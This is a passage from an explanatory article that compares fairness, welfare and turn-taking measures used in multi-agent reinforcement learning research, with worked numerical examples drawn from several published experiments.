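However, Nash welfare depends heavily on where zero is set. B scores 0 whether the other three agents have 50, 40 and 30 or a million each, so it ranks below C, where everyone has 2. Researchers sometimes avoid this by adding a small constant to each return. If we add 1 before taking the geometric mean and subtract it afterwards, B scores about 15. Adding 5 instead gives 20.7, which puts B above A, so the choice of constant can change the ranking.

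Negative returns cause worse problems for Nash welfare, since the product of two losses is positive. It is also 0 for both the Harvest runs that Jaques and colleagues discarded and a Clean Up group whose cleaner never eats, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

### Weighting agents by rank

Generalised Gini welfare lets the researcher choose how much extra weight the poorer agents get. Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

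W = w₁R₍₁₎ + w₂R₍₂₎ + … + w_N R₍N₎

where R₍₁₎ is the lowest return, R₍N₎ is the highest, and the weights fall from w₁ to w_N. Equal weights would give the total, and putting all the weight on the lowest return would give Rawls's rule. If each weight is enormously larger than the next, the ranking approaches leximin.

Zimmer and colleagues require a fair welfare function to ignore which agent gets which return, to rise when one agent gains and none loses, and to satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle. Positive, strictly decreasing weights meet all three conditions. Equal weights fail the last one, because a transfer between agents leaves the total unchanged.

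With Sen's weights for four people (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1), B scores 22 and A scores 20. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each divided by 15 so that they add up to 1, B's score falls to 16.7, which is below A's.

In *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), the economist Arthur Okun suggested thinking about such weights by imagining that money is carried from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket, and deciding how much could leak out before you would stop. The last column below gives the most the richest agent could lose when the poorest gains 1 without the score falling, provided the agents stay in the same order.

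| Rule | A | B | C | Acceptable loss to the richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 20 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean × plain equality score | 20 | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| Mean × corrected equality score | 20 | 16.7 | 2 | any |
| Lowest return | 20 | 0 | 2 | any |
| Nash welfare | 20 | 0 | 2 | depends on their returns |
| Rank weights 4, 3, 2, 1 | 20 | 22 | 2 | 4 |
| Rank weights 8, 4, 2, 1 | 20 | 16.7 | 2 | 8 |

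Each of these rules gives 20 when everybody has 20, so you can read B's score as the equal return that would be as good as B. With the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, giving everyone 16.7 would be as good as B, although the total would be 67 instead of 120.

With rank weights, the value of helping an agent oddly depends on how many others are poorer. Another method applies a concave function to each return before summing, so that each extra unit counts for less the more an agent has. This is close to the view that Parfit proposed in place of equality.

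Zimmer and colleagues describe a family of such rules, called α-fairness, in which a larger α gives more weight to low returns. Adding up logarithms, as Xu and colleagues did in Clean Up, corresponds to α = 1 and gives the same ranking as Nash welfare. With α = 0.5, B is as good as an equal return of 22.3 for every agent, so it beats A. With α = 0.9, B is as good as an equal return of only 2.2, just above C. A and B swap ranks at an α of about 0.58, and few people are likely to have a strong opinion about whether α should be 0.55 or 0.6.

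### Training agents on a welfare function

A welfare function can be a training goal as well as a score. Zimmer and colleagues consider a designer who controls all the agents and wants them to be fair to a set of users, such as drivers at different junctions. At each update, their method estimates every user's expected return and weights each user by how much welfare would rise if that return rose slightly. With generalised Gini welfare, the currently worst-off user gets the largest weight. Each agent then shifts its policy towards actions that raise the weighted sum of expected returns.

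Zimmer and colleagues give each agent a selfish network, which learns to raise the return of the agent's own users, and a team network, which learns to raise welfare. This design is meant to avoid the problem that Guo and colleagues saw with common rewards, where the shared reward didn't show which of an agent's actions had helped. The team network receives the selfish network's recommendation as an input, along with the current returns of neighbouring agents. Early in training, agents mostly act on the selfish network, but they do so less and less often, and by the halfway point they act only on the team network.

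In one test, ten agents collected resources on a grid, and each agent became larger and faster as it collected more, so an early lead tended to grow. Zimmer and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Jiang and Lu (2019), which is designed to achieve a low coefficient of variation. Agents trained on generalised Gini welfare collected more in total than agents trained with the earlier method, and shared it more evenly. Agents trained with α = 0.9 did better than the earlier method on the total and the lowest return, but not on the coefficient of variation.

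Another test used traffic lights at nine junctions, with negative waiting time as the reward. Nash welfare and α-fairness don't work directly with negative rewards, but generalised Gini welfare does, and agents trained on it had the shortest waits. Jiang and Lu's method spread the waiting more evenly than switching the lights at random, but it had the longest total wait of all the methods. This is a practical reason to include the amount of reward, as well as its distribution, in the training goal.

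The weights in these experiments halved from each agent to the next richer one. In a group of four, the poorest agent therefore counts 8 times as much as the richest. Among the ten agents on the grid, the poorest counts 512 times as much, and the two poorest together have about three quarters of the total weight. The same rule favours the worst off far more in a large group than in a small one, so researchers who reuse it should check that they still agree with the weights it produces.

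The method also applies the welfare function to expected returns, not to the returns in each episode. If a coin toss in each episode gives one agent 10 and the other nothing, as in the example about Harsanyi's theorem, the lowest expected return is 5 but the lowest return in every episode is 0. Averaging first therefore rates this arrangement as perfectly equal, while applying the function first rates it as the worst possible. If the returns stand for food and the episodes for years, applying the function first is surely right, because one agent gets no food each year.

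### Choosing the weights

The choice of weights doesn't always affect the ranking. Take an outcome with returns of 40, 40, 40 and 10. Its lowest return, the sum of its two lowest, the sum of its three lowest and its total are all higher than B's. The economist Anthony Shorrocks showed in 1983 that when one outcome is higher on all these sums, every welfare function that meets the three fairness conditions ranks it higher. This outcome therefore ranks above B under every such function, even though agent 1 gets 10 less than in B.

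A and B fail this test because A has the higher lowest return and the higher sum of the two lowest (40 against 30), but B has the higher sum of the three lowest (70 against 60) and the higher total. A researcher who ranks A and B with a single number therefore makes an ethical choice, whether through rank weights, an exponent, a value of α or a correction for group size. That choice is still contestable if the result is called "social welfare". It would help if researchers also reported the weights at which their ranking reverses, so that readers who disagree with the chosen weights could see whether their own would change the ranking.

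Some people conclude that researchers should publish the total and the distribution separately, without weights. Defenders of combined numbers reply that this only postpones the choice of weights. If a table lists 80 and 1 for A, and 120 and 0.67 for B, anyone who uses it to decide between them has to weigh the two numbers, perhaps without noticing, and may weigh them differently the next time.

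## Reporting several measures side by side

Researchers who don't want to choose weights can report total reward, its distribution and the state of the resource separately. Perolat and colleagues thought that no single number was enough, and their experiment provides the best evidence for reporting the measures separately. Total reward collapsed and then recovered mostly because the agents had learned to attack one another.

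### The peace score

Alongside the total, the equality score and the sustainability score, Perolat and colleagues computed a peace score, which is the average number of agents in play at each time step:

P = E[N × T − (steps in time-out, summed over all agents)] / T

Twelve agents that never hit one another score 12. Each hit with the time-out beam removes an agent for 25 steps, so 120 hits in a 1,000-step episode take away 3,000 of the group's 12,000 agent-steps and lower the score to 9.

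The peace score depends only on removals, so missed shots and stripping the orchard don't change it. It also doesn't depend on which agents are hit. The score is 11 whether forty hits keep one agent out for the whole episode or remove each of the twelve agents three or four times. Demir and colleagues describe the peace score as the degree to which agents defect, but in Commons Harvest an agent can defect without firing, by eating the last apples in a patch.

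The measure also applies only to games in which agents can put one another out of play. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit only moves its target to a random starting point, so every agent stays in play. The researchers instead count how often agents use the beam.

### Three phases of learning

Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent alone on a small map. Its return rose steadily, and it nearly found the best possible route, which kept the apples growing. The learning algorithm can therefore find a sustainable policy when the agent that overharvests suffers all of the resulting loss.

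They then put twelve agents on a large open map. Each had its own small neural network and learned only from its own apples. The agents chose every action at random at first, and the share of random actions fell to 10% during training.

| | Up to about episode 900 | About episodes 900 to 1,500 | After about episode 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | close to its highest level | falls to less than half its starting level | recovers to slightly above its starting level |
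| Sustainability score | falls steadily | drops sharply | recovers to slightly above its starting level |
| Peace score | rises | near its peak | falls steadily |

In the first phase, which the researchers call naïvety, agents got nothing from firing the beam and soon stopped, so the peace score rose. In the second phase, tragedy, the agents harvested faster than the apples could regrow.

The third phase, maturity, began when agents discovered that, when apples were scarce, they could hit a rival and take the apples it would have eaten. They later learned to do this when apples were more plentiful too. With fewer agents eating, apples lasted to the end of the episode. The researchers put "solved" in quotation marks when describing this outcome because the agents had only reduced the number of harvesters to what the orchard could support.

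### Changing who can fire

If removals caused the recovery, a group without the beam should do worse. Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment with the beam disabled, and the sustainability score ended considerably lower. Agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode. The peace score stayed at 12, the best possible value, because no agent could be removed.

This control is good evidence that the beam mattered, but the beam can help in two ways. It reduces the number of agents eating, and it lets an agent defend an area. The run in which only one of the twelve agents could fire shows the second effect. That agent kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory while the other eleven depleted most of the map. Economists would expect this, since an owner who can keep others out benefits from leaving apples to regrow.

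A group average can hide such a territory. If the owner collected its apples at step 500 on average and the others at step 250, the group's sustainability score would be 271.

The researchers also mixed trained agents that fired the beam with trained agents that didn't, and drew a Schelling diagram of the results. Late in training, an agent earned more by firing no matter how many others fired, so self-interested agents would all end up firing. But the average return was highest when seven agents held their fire and the rest fired. If the rest had also stopped, the peace score would have risen but total reward would have fallen.

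### Four maps

In another experiment, all twelve agents could fire, and the researchers varied how easily an agent could keep others out of part of the orchard. The basic map had four walled regions with one entrance each. A second map had three entrances to each region, and a third had no inner walls. These three maps had the same apples in the same places, so any difference in results came from the walls. A fourth map had single entrances like the first, but apples grew closer together in one corner, so they regrew faster there.

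Returns were more unequal on the maps with single entrances. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the reward for a long time, and on the map with the denser corner, the others never caught up. Learning first brought no such advantage on the map with extra entrances or the map without inner walls.

### What one measure would have shown

Someone who saw only the total reward at the end of training might conclude that the agents had learned to manage the orchard, and the sustainability score would support that conclusion. By the peace score alone, the group did best around the time the orchard collapsed, and the group without a beam did even better. The equality scores on the four maps would suggest removing walls, but they don't show whether any apples were left.

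A graph of the total over training already shows the collapse and the recovery, so Perolat and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that events like these could not have been detected without the four measures and their other analyses. The peace score helped explain the recovery. The sustainability score added less, since it mostly rose and fell with the total after the first phase. The researchers also watched recordings of the agents and ran the control without the beam. Without these, they could not have ruled out coincidence when the peace score fell as the total rose.

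The third phase may also depend on details of the set-up. *Gossip Agents* (2026) reports a Harvest experiment with ten agents that used the same kind of learning algorithm and could also remove one another. In its baseline, where agents learned only from their own apples, the average return peaked near 67 early in training, then fell to about 50 and did not recover.

### A water system

*A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020) reports a conflict between measures in a very different setting. In its simulation, four controllers open and close valves to send water from one treatment plant to different users, such as industry and agriculture. A controller's reward is the water it delivers plus a tenth of what its neighbours deliver.

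The plant starts with 0.5 units of water, and each open valve takes 0.025 units per step. In the main test, 0.055 units flow in per step. If all four valves stay open, the plant loses 0.045 units per step and runs dry within 12 steps, which ends the episode. Over 100 steps, 6 units are available and four open valves would take 10, so the valves must be closed about 40% of the time.

Pretorius and colleagues trained controllers with seven algorithms at several rates of inflow. They classed a policy as cooperating if it kept its valve closed more than 35% of the time and as defecting if it did so less than 25% of the time. They then tested different mixtures of cooperating and defecting policies.

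Three of the algorithms let neighbouring controllers learn to send each other messages. When all the controllers cooperated, one of these algorithms, NeurComm, scored higher than the other two on total reward and sustainability but lower on equality. It was also the only one of the seven algorithms whose controllers had no incentive to defect.

The researchers regard NeurComm as the most successful algorithm. They criticise the other two communicating algorithms because, in the arrangements those systems would settle into, cooperating and defecting controllers got different amounts of water. They seem less worried by NeurComm's lower equality when everyone cooperates. That may be reasonable, because NeurComm is stable and delivers more water. But a city where the worst-served users had no other supply might choose differently, and it could do so because the researchers reported the equality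 score separately.

Pretorius and colleagues also point out that an unequal or inefficient system may appear to work because nothing visibly fails. This is a reason to measure several outcomes even when nobody suspects a problem.

### Who chooses the measures

Reporting several measures gives researchers some freedom to choose the ones that favour their method. Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good, and researchers compare them on four measures that vary independently. The new method has a 15 in 16 chance of coming out ahead on at least one. Real measures are correlated, so the chance is lower in practice, but a win on one measure is still weak evidence if the researchers could have picked any of them.

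Researchers who measure more than total reward use quite different sets of measures. In their 2023 review, Du and colleagues list 28 representative methods for social dilemmas and name only three that were tested with the sustainability and equality scores. That count is probably slightly low, since Jaques and colleagues, whose method is on the list, also used an equality score. Some of the methods were also tested in simple games where the timing of rewards means little. The review's list of metrics doesn't include the peace score.

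Many other measures apply to only one task or method. When agents can give each other rewards, researchers count the gifts. In the game Coins, they count how often agents collect coins of their own colour. Other researchers measure how far apart agents stay or how they take turns. Du and colleagues call for general measures that would allow standard comparisons between methods.

The next table shows which of the four 2017 measures some later studies used.

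| Study | Total | Equality | Sustainability | Peace | Also reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no | waste cleaned |
| Pretorius and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no | time with valve closed |
| Wei and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | amount and equality of cleaning |
| *Beyond Scalar Rewards* | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| *Gossip Agents* | yes | yes | yes | yes | accuracy of punishment |

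Some of these differences have good reasons. Valve controllers can't remove one another, and neither can the agents in Hughes and colleagues' study, whose beam imposes a fine. Still, the differences make it hard to compare results across studies. Hughes and colleagues also use P for the amount of waste cleaned, though it stood for peace in 2017.

Where a measure appears also matters. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested a method in which agents compare rewards with their neighbours and adjust their own. For a Harvest game with twelve agents, the main text gives the sustainability score, and an appendix gives the total, equality and peace. They had a reason to leave total reward out of the main text, since they changed the size of the rewards during training. But they describe the methods with the highest sustainability scores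 as the most cooperative. Agents in this game can take one another out of action for 25 steps, and the 2017 experiment showed that this can produce a high sustainability score, so a reader needs the peace score from the appendix to judge the claim.

Researchers can largely avoid this problem by choosing their measures before running the experiment and reporting all of them together. But they still have to decide which conditions to test. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) argues that results for one way of linking the agents' rewards are "systematically incomplete" in mixed-motive games, because methods may rank differently under another. With four measures and five ways of linking rewards, each method has 20 results, and few readers will compare them all.

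### Weights return in the summary

Separate measures often don't give an overall ranking of two groups, because each group is ahead on some of them. If four measures are independent, one group will be ahead on all of them only one time in eight. Researchers who report many conditions therefore often combine the measures for their readers.

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a recent paper, combines the five GovSim measures into one score. Survival time, survival rate and low over-usage each have a weight of 2/8, and total catch and equality each have 1/8. The researchers told language models playing GovSim how they and the other agents felt about one another, for instance that two fishermen were hostile. They used the score to compare conditions that varied the model, the kind of relationship, and which pairs of agents had positive or negative relationships.

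The researchers call the score "sustainability-oriented", and three quarters of its weight goes to measures of whether the resource lasts. The table gives the score for four imaginary groups of five agents in the fishing game, with the catch measured against the maximum of 650 tons and over-usage against an equal share of the sustainable catch.

| What the agents do | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
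| Each takes 10 tons every month | 99 |
| One takes 50 tons every month, the others nothing | 84 |
| Nobody takes anything | 75 |
| Each takes 10 tons for six months, then all empty the lake | 56 |

The third row counts the undefined equality score as zero. Counting it as perfect equality would raise the group's overall score to 88. Either way, a group that catches no fish scores well above one that catches 400 tons and shares them equally. If all five measures had the same weight, the third group would score 60 and the fourth 61. People who care mainly about the lake may be happy with the original ranking, but people who depend on the fish probably wouldn't be.

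The weights matter less when the differences are large. With three GPT-4.1 agents, the score was 81 points higher when all the agents had friendly attitudes than when all were hostile. Catch and equality together can account for at most 25 of those points, so friendly groups must have done much better at preserving the resource. Small differences are harder to interpret. In one condition with five agents, a Llama model's score differed by only 0.3 points between positive relationships and no mention of relationships. Perhaps nothing changed, or perhaps the fish lasted longer and the agents shared them less evenly. Readers can't tell which from the combined score, so it would help to publish the five measures for every condition next to it.

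### When a conflict is useful

Defenders of separate measures can accept that these measures often leave a choice open, but reply that a conflict between them is itself a result, because researchers can use it to decide where to look. In 2017, a rising total and a falling peace score together pointed to the removals.

In *Gossip Agents*, a newer example, agents formed opinions of one another, for instance by marking down an agent that ate one of the last apples in view, and each agent's reputation became part of its reward. When agents shared their opinions with the whole group, total reward and sustainability were higher than with private opinions or local gossip, but equality was lower than among agents with no reputations. The first two measures alone would have given the researchers no reason to look for a problem. They suggest that equality fell because everyone could recognise an agent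 with a bad reputation and hit it repeatedly. They haven't confirmed this, but they could test it by checking which agents spent the most time out of play.

Similar conflicts between measures appear even when all the agents share a goal. *Coordination Matters* (2026) studied cooperative teams that had to divide up tasks. In some teams with high returns, agents still got in one another's way and some sat idle, while some teams with less interference earned lower returns.

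The GovSim study kept its measures separate in a second experiment, where groups of three models debated exam questions. When the models were told to follow one another's lead instead of resisting it, groups that initially disagreed reached a consensus 77% of the time, up from 34%. But 58% of those consensuses were correct, down from 67%. The researchers therefore recommend reporting agreement together with accuracy, and the same argument applies to their fishing groups.

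Reporting separate measures is also useful when they agree. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues plotted each language model's average return against the Gini coefficient. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return in both games and one of the most even distributions, so someone choosing it for its total reward would not have had to accept much more inequality.

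## Which agents are compared, and over what period

Researchers who report total reward and equality separately must still choose which agents to compare and how many rounds of rewards to add up first. The same history can look fair or unfair depending on these choices.

### One round or the whole run

Suppose there are three groups of four agents, and the agents in each group compete for one prize per round. In the first group, they win in strict rotation. In the second, a fair draw picks each winner, and in the third, agent 1 always wins. The table gives the equality score of the agents' totals after different numbers of rounds. For the second group, the score is an average over all possible draws.

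| Rounds counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rotation | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair draw | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| One permanent winner | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After one round, all three groups have the worst possible score for four agents. After 400 rounds, the draw scores almost as well as the rotation.

The right period depends on whether agents can save the prize. If they can, as with money, only the long-run total matters, and the rotation is fair. If the prize is a day's food that doesn't keep, each agent goes hungry three days out of four, and equal totals at the end of the year don't make up for that. But scoring each round separately and averaging the results understates the rotation's fairness, because it gives the rotation 0.25, the same score as a permanent monopoly.

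Totals also leave out the order of wins. Two agents end with two prizes each whether they win in the order ABAB or AABB. If a win means crossing a single-lane bridge, B waits longer under AABB. The totals under AABB also depend more on when the run stops, because after two rounds A has won both prizes.

### Whether an early lead lasts

An equality score for each episode doesn't show whether the same agent is always ahead, since the score stays the same when two agents swap returns. Perolat and colleagues checked this on their four orchard maps by picking the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes of training and following its reward afterwards. Its lead lasted on the map with a denser corner but eventually faded on the basic map with one entrance per region.

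Two groups can have the same inequality within each episode but very different inequality over many episodes. The gap between agents' total rewards grows with every episode if the same agent always earns the most, but shrinks relative to what they have earned if agents take turns earning the most.

An agent picked for being ahead has probably also been lucky, so some of its lead should fade even if the other agents don't improve. The fading lead on the basic map therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the other agents learned to compete, and it is weaker evidence than the lead that persisted on the map with the denser corner.

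### The Honey-Jar Game

In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) proposed measures of turn-taking and tested them in a simple game about bear cubs that share a jar of honey and can't communicate. Each cub starts two steps from the jar and, at every time step, either moves closer or stays where it is. The episode ends as soon as any cub reaches the jar.

A cub that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets 100 divided by the number of cubs in the game, or by the square of that number in a second version. If all arrive together, the opening jams and nobody gets anything. The group earns the most when exactly one cub arrives in each episode, and the cubs can share that reward equally by taking turns.

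The reference pattern is perfect alternation, in which every agent wins alone exactly once in any n consecutive episodes, where n is the number of agents. The first n winners can come in any order, but that order then has to repeat. The sequence ABBAABBA doesn't qualify because B wins both the second and third episodes, even though A and B each win once in episodes 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8.

Earlier studies of a related two-player game often used reward fairness, which is the lowest total reward divided by the highest. Papadopoulos and colleagues exclude agents that received nothing from this ratio, so rewards of 100, 100 and 0 have a reward fairness of 1. The equality score is also based on totals but does not have this fault. It is 0.67 for the same rewards.

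### Scoring each window

To measure turn-taking, Papadopoulos and colleagues slide a window of n episodes along the run, score each window from 0 to 1, and average the scores. They define three main versions:

CALT = (agents that arrived / total arrivals)² × average of (n − arrivals in the episode) / (n − 1)

EALT = (episodes with a single winner × agents that arrived) / n²

AALT = agents with exactly one sole win / total arrivals

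"Agents that arrived" counts each agent once per window, no matter how often it reached the jar. The last factor in CALT is 1 if every episode has a single winner and 0 if all agents always arrive together.

In the researchers' example, three agents play six episodes with the outcomes A, B, C, AB, C, A, where AB means that A and B arrived together. The six episodes form four overlapping windows of three episodes each. The researchers give the CALT and AALT values, and the EALT values follow from the formula.

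| Window | CALT | EALT | AALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, AB | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| C, AB, C | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0 |
| AB, C, A | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the second window, all three agents reach the jar, but there are four arrivals. The first factor of CALT is therefore (3/4)², or 0.56, and the tie lowers the second factor to 5/6, which gives 0.47. The third window has the same CALT and EALT as the second, even though C wins alone twice and the others never do. AALT, the strictest of the three measures, is the only one that differs between these two windows. It falls to 0 in the third because no agent has exactly one sole win.

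If x of the n agents take perfect turns and the rest never arrive, CALT equals (x/n)². Multiplying the square root of any CALT score by n therefore gives the equivalent number of agents taking perfect turns.

### Comparing with random play

Agents that act at random sometimes take turns by accident, so a CALT score above 0 is not evidence of coordination. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes in which every agent chose between moving and staying with equal probability. Two such agents should tie by arriving together in about 5 of every 27 episodes and otherwise be equally likely to win. A window of two episodes has a CALT of 1 if each agent wins once, 0.25 if the same agent wins twice, 0.22 if one episode is a tie, and 0 if both are. Weighted by how often they should occur, these values average about 0.48, and the researchers measured 0.486.

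Agents were then trained with tabular Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. The next table covers agents that could see who had won the previous episode.

| Number of agents | CALT, random play | CALT, trained agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.322 | −34% |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.142 | −60% |
| 5 | 0.243 | 0.062 | −74% |
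| 8 | 0.147 | 0.047 | −68% |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.048 | −57% |

A CALT of 0.3 is worse than chance for two agents but nearly three times the chance level for ten, so the meaning of a score depends on the number of agents. The ten trained agents score the same as 2.2 agents taking perfect turns, while ten random agents score the same as 3.3. Because collisions also affect the score, the 2.2 figure doesn't mean that about two of the trained agents took turns.

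Reward fairness was often above 0.9 in the same experiments, although it fell to 0.64 in one setting with three agents. With five agents it was 0.96. All five probably received some reward, because they began by moving mostly at random. If so, their equality score must have been about 0.99. Someone who looked only at how total reward was distributed would have thought the group was sharing the jar well.

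Part of this apparent fairness may come from early exploration, because the ratio covers the whole training run and random movement spreads rewards evenly. The alternation score rose while the agents were exploring and fell below the random level as they stopped exploring. Reward fairness might have looked worse if the researchers had computed it only for the end of training.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure, including that an agent that gives way now benefits only several episodes later, and these simple learners can't connect the two. They also trained agents that saw only the current positions, and with ten of these, EALT was 92% below random play. The researchers say that both kinds of agent could in principle represent perfect alternation, but this seems wrong for agents that see only positions. Every episode starts from the same positions, so if these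 agents follow fixed policies without random moves, every episode ends the same way. The agents that remember the last winner are therefore the fairer test.

These results show that one kind of learner failed with one set of training settings, and more capable learners may do better. The researchers tried a neural network once, with three agents that saw only positions. Its CALT was 0.126, compared with 0.134 for the tabular agents and 0.359 for random play.

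The measures also assume one indivisible prize per episode, to which every agent has an equal claim. In Commons Harvest, several agents can eat at once. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest counting the agent with the highest reward as the winner in such games. But if one agent gets 51 apples and another 49 in every episode, the first would win every time and look like a monopolist.

### A faster measure that misses the order

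In a May 2026 follow-up, *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues proposed Rotational Periodicity, a measure that is quicker to compute. It averages two scores for each agent. The frequency score is 1 if the agent has its equal share of sole wins. The rhythm score takes the agent's average wait between wins and the ideal wait of n − 1 episodes, and divides the smaller by the larger.

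In ABBAABBA, A waits 2, 0 and 2 episodes between its wins. Its average wait is 4/3, against an ideal of 1, so its rhythm score is 0.75. B's score is 0.80, counting its waits at the start and end of the run. Each agent wins half the episodes, so the combined score is 0.89, compared with 1 for perfect alternation.

The rhythm score has a serious flaw, which a third sequence makes clear.

| Order of wins | Equality score | AALT | CALT | Rotational Periodicity | Longest wait |
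|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ABBAABBA | 1 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 2 |
| AAAABBBB | 1 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 1 | 4 |

In AAAABBBB, A has three waits of 0 and then one of 4, so its average wait is 1, the ideal. B's average is also 1, so the sequence gets a perfect score even though each agent monopolises the jar for half the run. An agent's waits always add up to the number of episodes it didn't win, so their average depends almost entirely on how many it won rather than when. The longest wait would be a better measure of rhythm and is just as quick to compute.

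Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Rotational Periodicity ranked 30 experimental configurations in nearly the same order as each of the three window scores, with rank correlations above 0.95. This is weaker support than it seems, because many of their trained agents stopped winning alone partway through training, which the frequency score already reflects, and dropping the rhythm score left the average correlation unchanged at 0.978. Rotational Periodicity was also 6 to 20 times faster to compute with two to ten agents, and 1,220 times faster in a timing test with 2,000.

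The follow-up mainly reports agents that saw only positions. With three or more such agents, reward fairness stayed above 0.92 while alternation was again worse than random. With two, one agent ended up monopolising the jar and reward fairness fell to 0.49, so the ordinary measure detected that failure. The follow-up gives gaps of 7% to 35% on CALT across its settings. These look smaller than the earlier 34% to 74% because the follow-up divides by the distance between random play and perfect alternation. For three agents, the same drop from 0.359 to 0.142 is 60% by the earlier method and 34% by the follow-up's.

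Trained agents also earned less total reward than random agents at every group size. In groups of three, trained agents earned 52% of the available reward and random agents earned 87%. Comparing total reward with random play would therefore have been enough to show that something had gone wrong, though not that the agents had failed to take turns.

Perfect alternation is the wrong target when some agents have a stronger claim than others. For such cases, the follow-up bases each agent's ideal wait on the share of wins it is entitled to, which somebody still has to decide. An agent entitled to half of the wins should wait one episode between them, and an agent entitled to a quarter should wait three.

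### Comparing groups of agents

People who worry about discrimination often compare groups, such as men and women, instead of individuals. In *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted three such measures from research on biased algorithms. In their example, human-driven and AI-driven cars share the same roads, and shorter and cheaper journeys earn more reward. Whether a human is driving is a protected attribute, meaning it shouldn't put a car at a disadvantage.

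Demographic parity requires cars with and without the attribute to have the same expected reward. Conditional statistical parity requires this only among cars that share some legitimate factor, such as top speed. Suppose slow cars earn a reward of 10 and fast cars earn 20, whoever drives them. If 80% of human-driven cars are slow and 80% of AI-driven cars are fast, the human-driven cars earn 12 on average and the AI-driven cars 18. This satisfies conditional statistical parity but violates demographic parity. The choice between them depends on whether top speed is a fair reason for one car to earn more than another.

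Counterfactual fairness holds when each car's expected reward would stay the same if every car's attribute were reversed and nothing else changed. But reversing all the attributes also changes the mix of cars on the road, which could by itself change a car's reward. For example, a road with one human driver and three AI drivers would become a road with three human drivers and one AI driver.

The 2024 paper measures demographic disparity by adding up positive and negative gaps between pairs of agents, so a gap of 10 in one pair cancels a gap of −10 in another. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the absolute difference between the groups' average rewards.

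The disparity between the groups' average returns depends heavily on how the researcher divides the agents. In outcome B, where the returns are 50, 40, 30 and 0, the disparity is 30 if agents 1 and 2 are compared with agents 3 and 4, 20 if agents 1 and 3 are compared with agents 2 and 4, and 10 if agents 1 and 4 are compared with agents 2 and 3. The equality score is 0.67 however the agents are grouped. The disparity can also be zero when returns within a group are very unequal. For example, if one group has returns of 40 and 0 and the other has 20 and 20, both average 20.

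La Malfa and colleagues built a training method, Fair-PPO, on these measures. It adds a two-part penalty to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard way of training agents. The first part is the difference between the groups' average returns in the last episode, and the second is the difference between their average expected rewards from the current state onwards. The researchers tried 25 combinations of weights for the two parts.

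Fair-PPO was first tested in a version of Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-growing game mentioned earlier, where half of the agents could move only every second turn. Many versions of Fair-PPO reduced the disparity between slow and fast agents compared with PPO, but they usually reduced reward too. FEN, the earlier method by Jiang and Lu, had the lowest disparity but did badly on the Gini index and average reward, because its agents ate berries until few were left. Group disparity is measured in units of reward, so unlike the Gini index, it shrinks when all returns fall by the same proportion.

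The second test was a simulated hospital. Three learning agents assign patients to wards, send escorts to patients with impaired mobility, and move doctors between wards. The fairness measure compares impaired patients with other patients, and none of the patients are learning agents. An equality score for the three agents' own rewards would not measure how the hospital treats impaired patients.

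| Method | Patients treated per day | Disparity between patient groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-PPO, lowest disparity | 69 | 5.31 |
| Fair-PPO, second lowest | 106 | 6.62 |
| PPO | 106 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, third setting reported | 106 | 6.98 |
| SOTO | 240 | 9.10 |
| FEN | 223 | 11.76 |

SOTO is the method by Zimmer and colleagues that combines a selfish and a team network. The fairest version of Fair-PPO treated 35% fewer patients than PPO, while the other two versions differed little from PPO. SOTO treated more than three times as many patients as the fairest version. If its patients also received much more reward on average, its larger absolute gap between patient groups could be a smaller proportion of what they received. Average rewards for each group would help to check this. An impaired patient is unlikely to prefer a hospital run by the fairest version of Fair-PPO just because the other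 patients there are treated almost as badly.

### Keeping track of individuals

Nguyen and colleagues object that an inequality index doesn't identify the agents that are badly off. Their tolerance-based measure, called Minimum Reallocation of Excess, therefore starts with a separate value for each agent. An agent's excess is

eᵢ = max(0, |Rᵢ − mean| − τ × mean)

where τ is the tolerance. The measure is half the sum of the distances between each agent's excess and the average excess.

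Four agents with returns of 40, 0, 40 and 0 show the most extreme form of the flaw described earlier. Each agent is 20 away from the mean, so with a tolerance of 20% each has an excess of 16. The measure is therefore 0, the same as if every agent had 20, while the equality score is 0.5.

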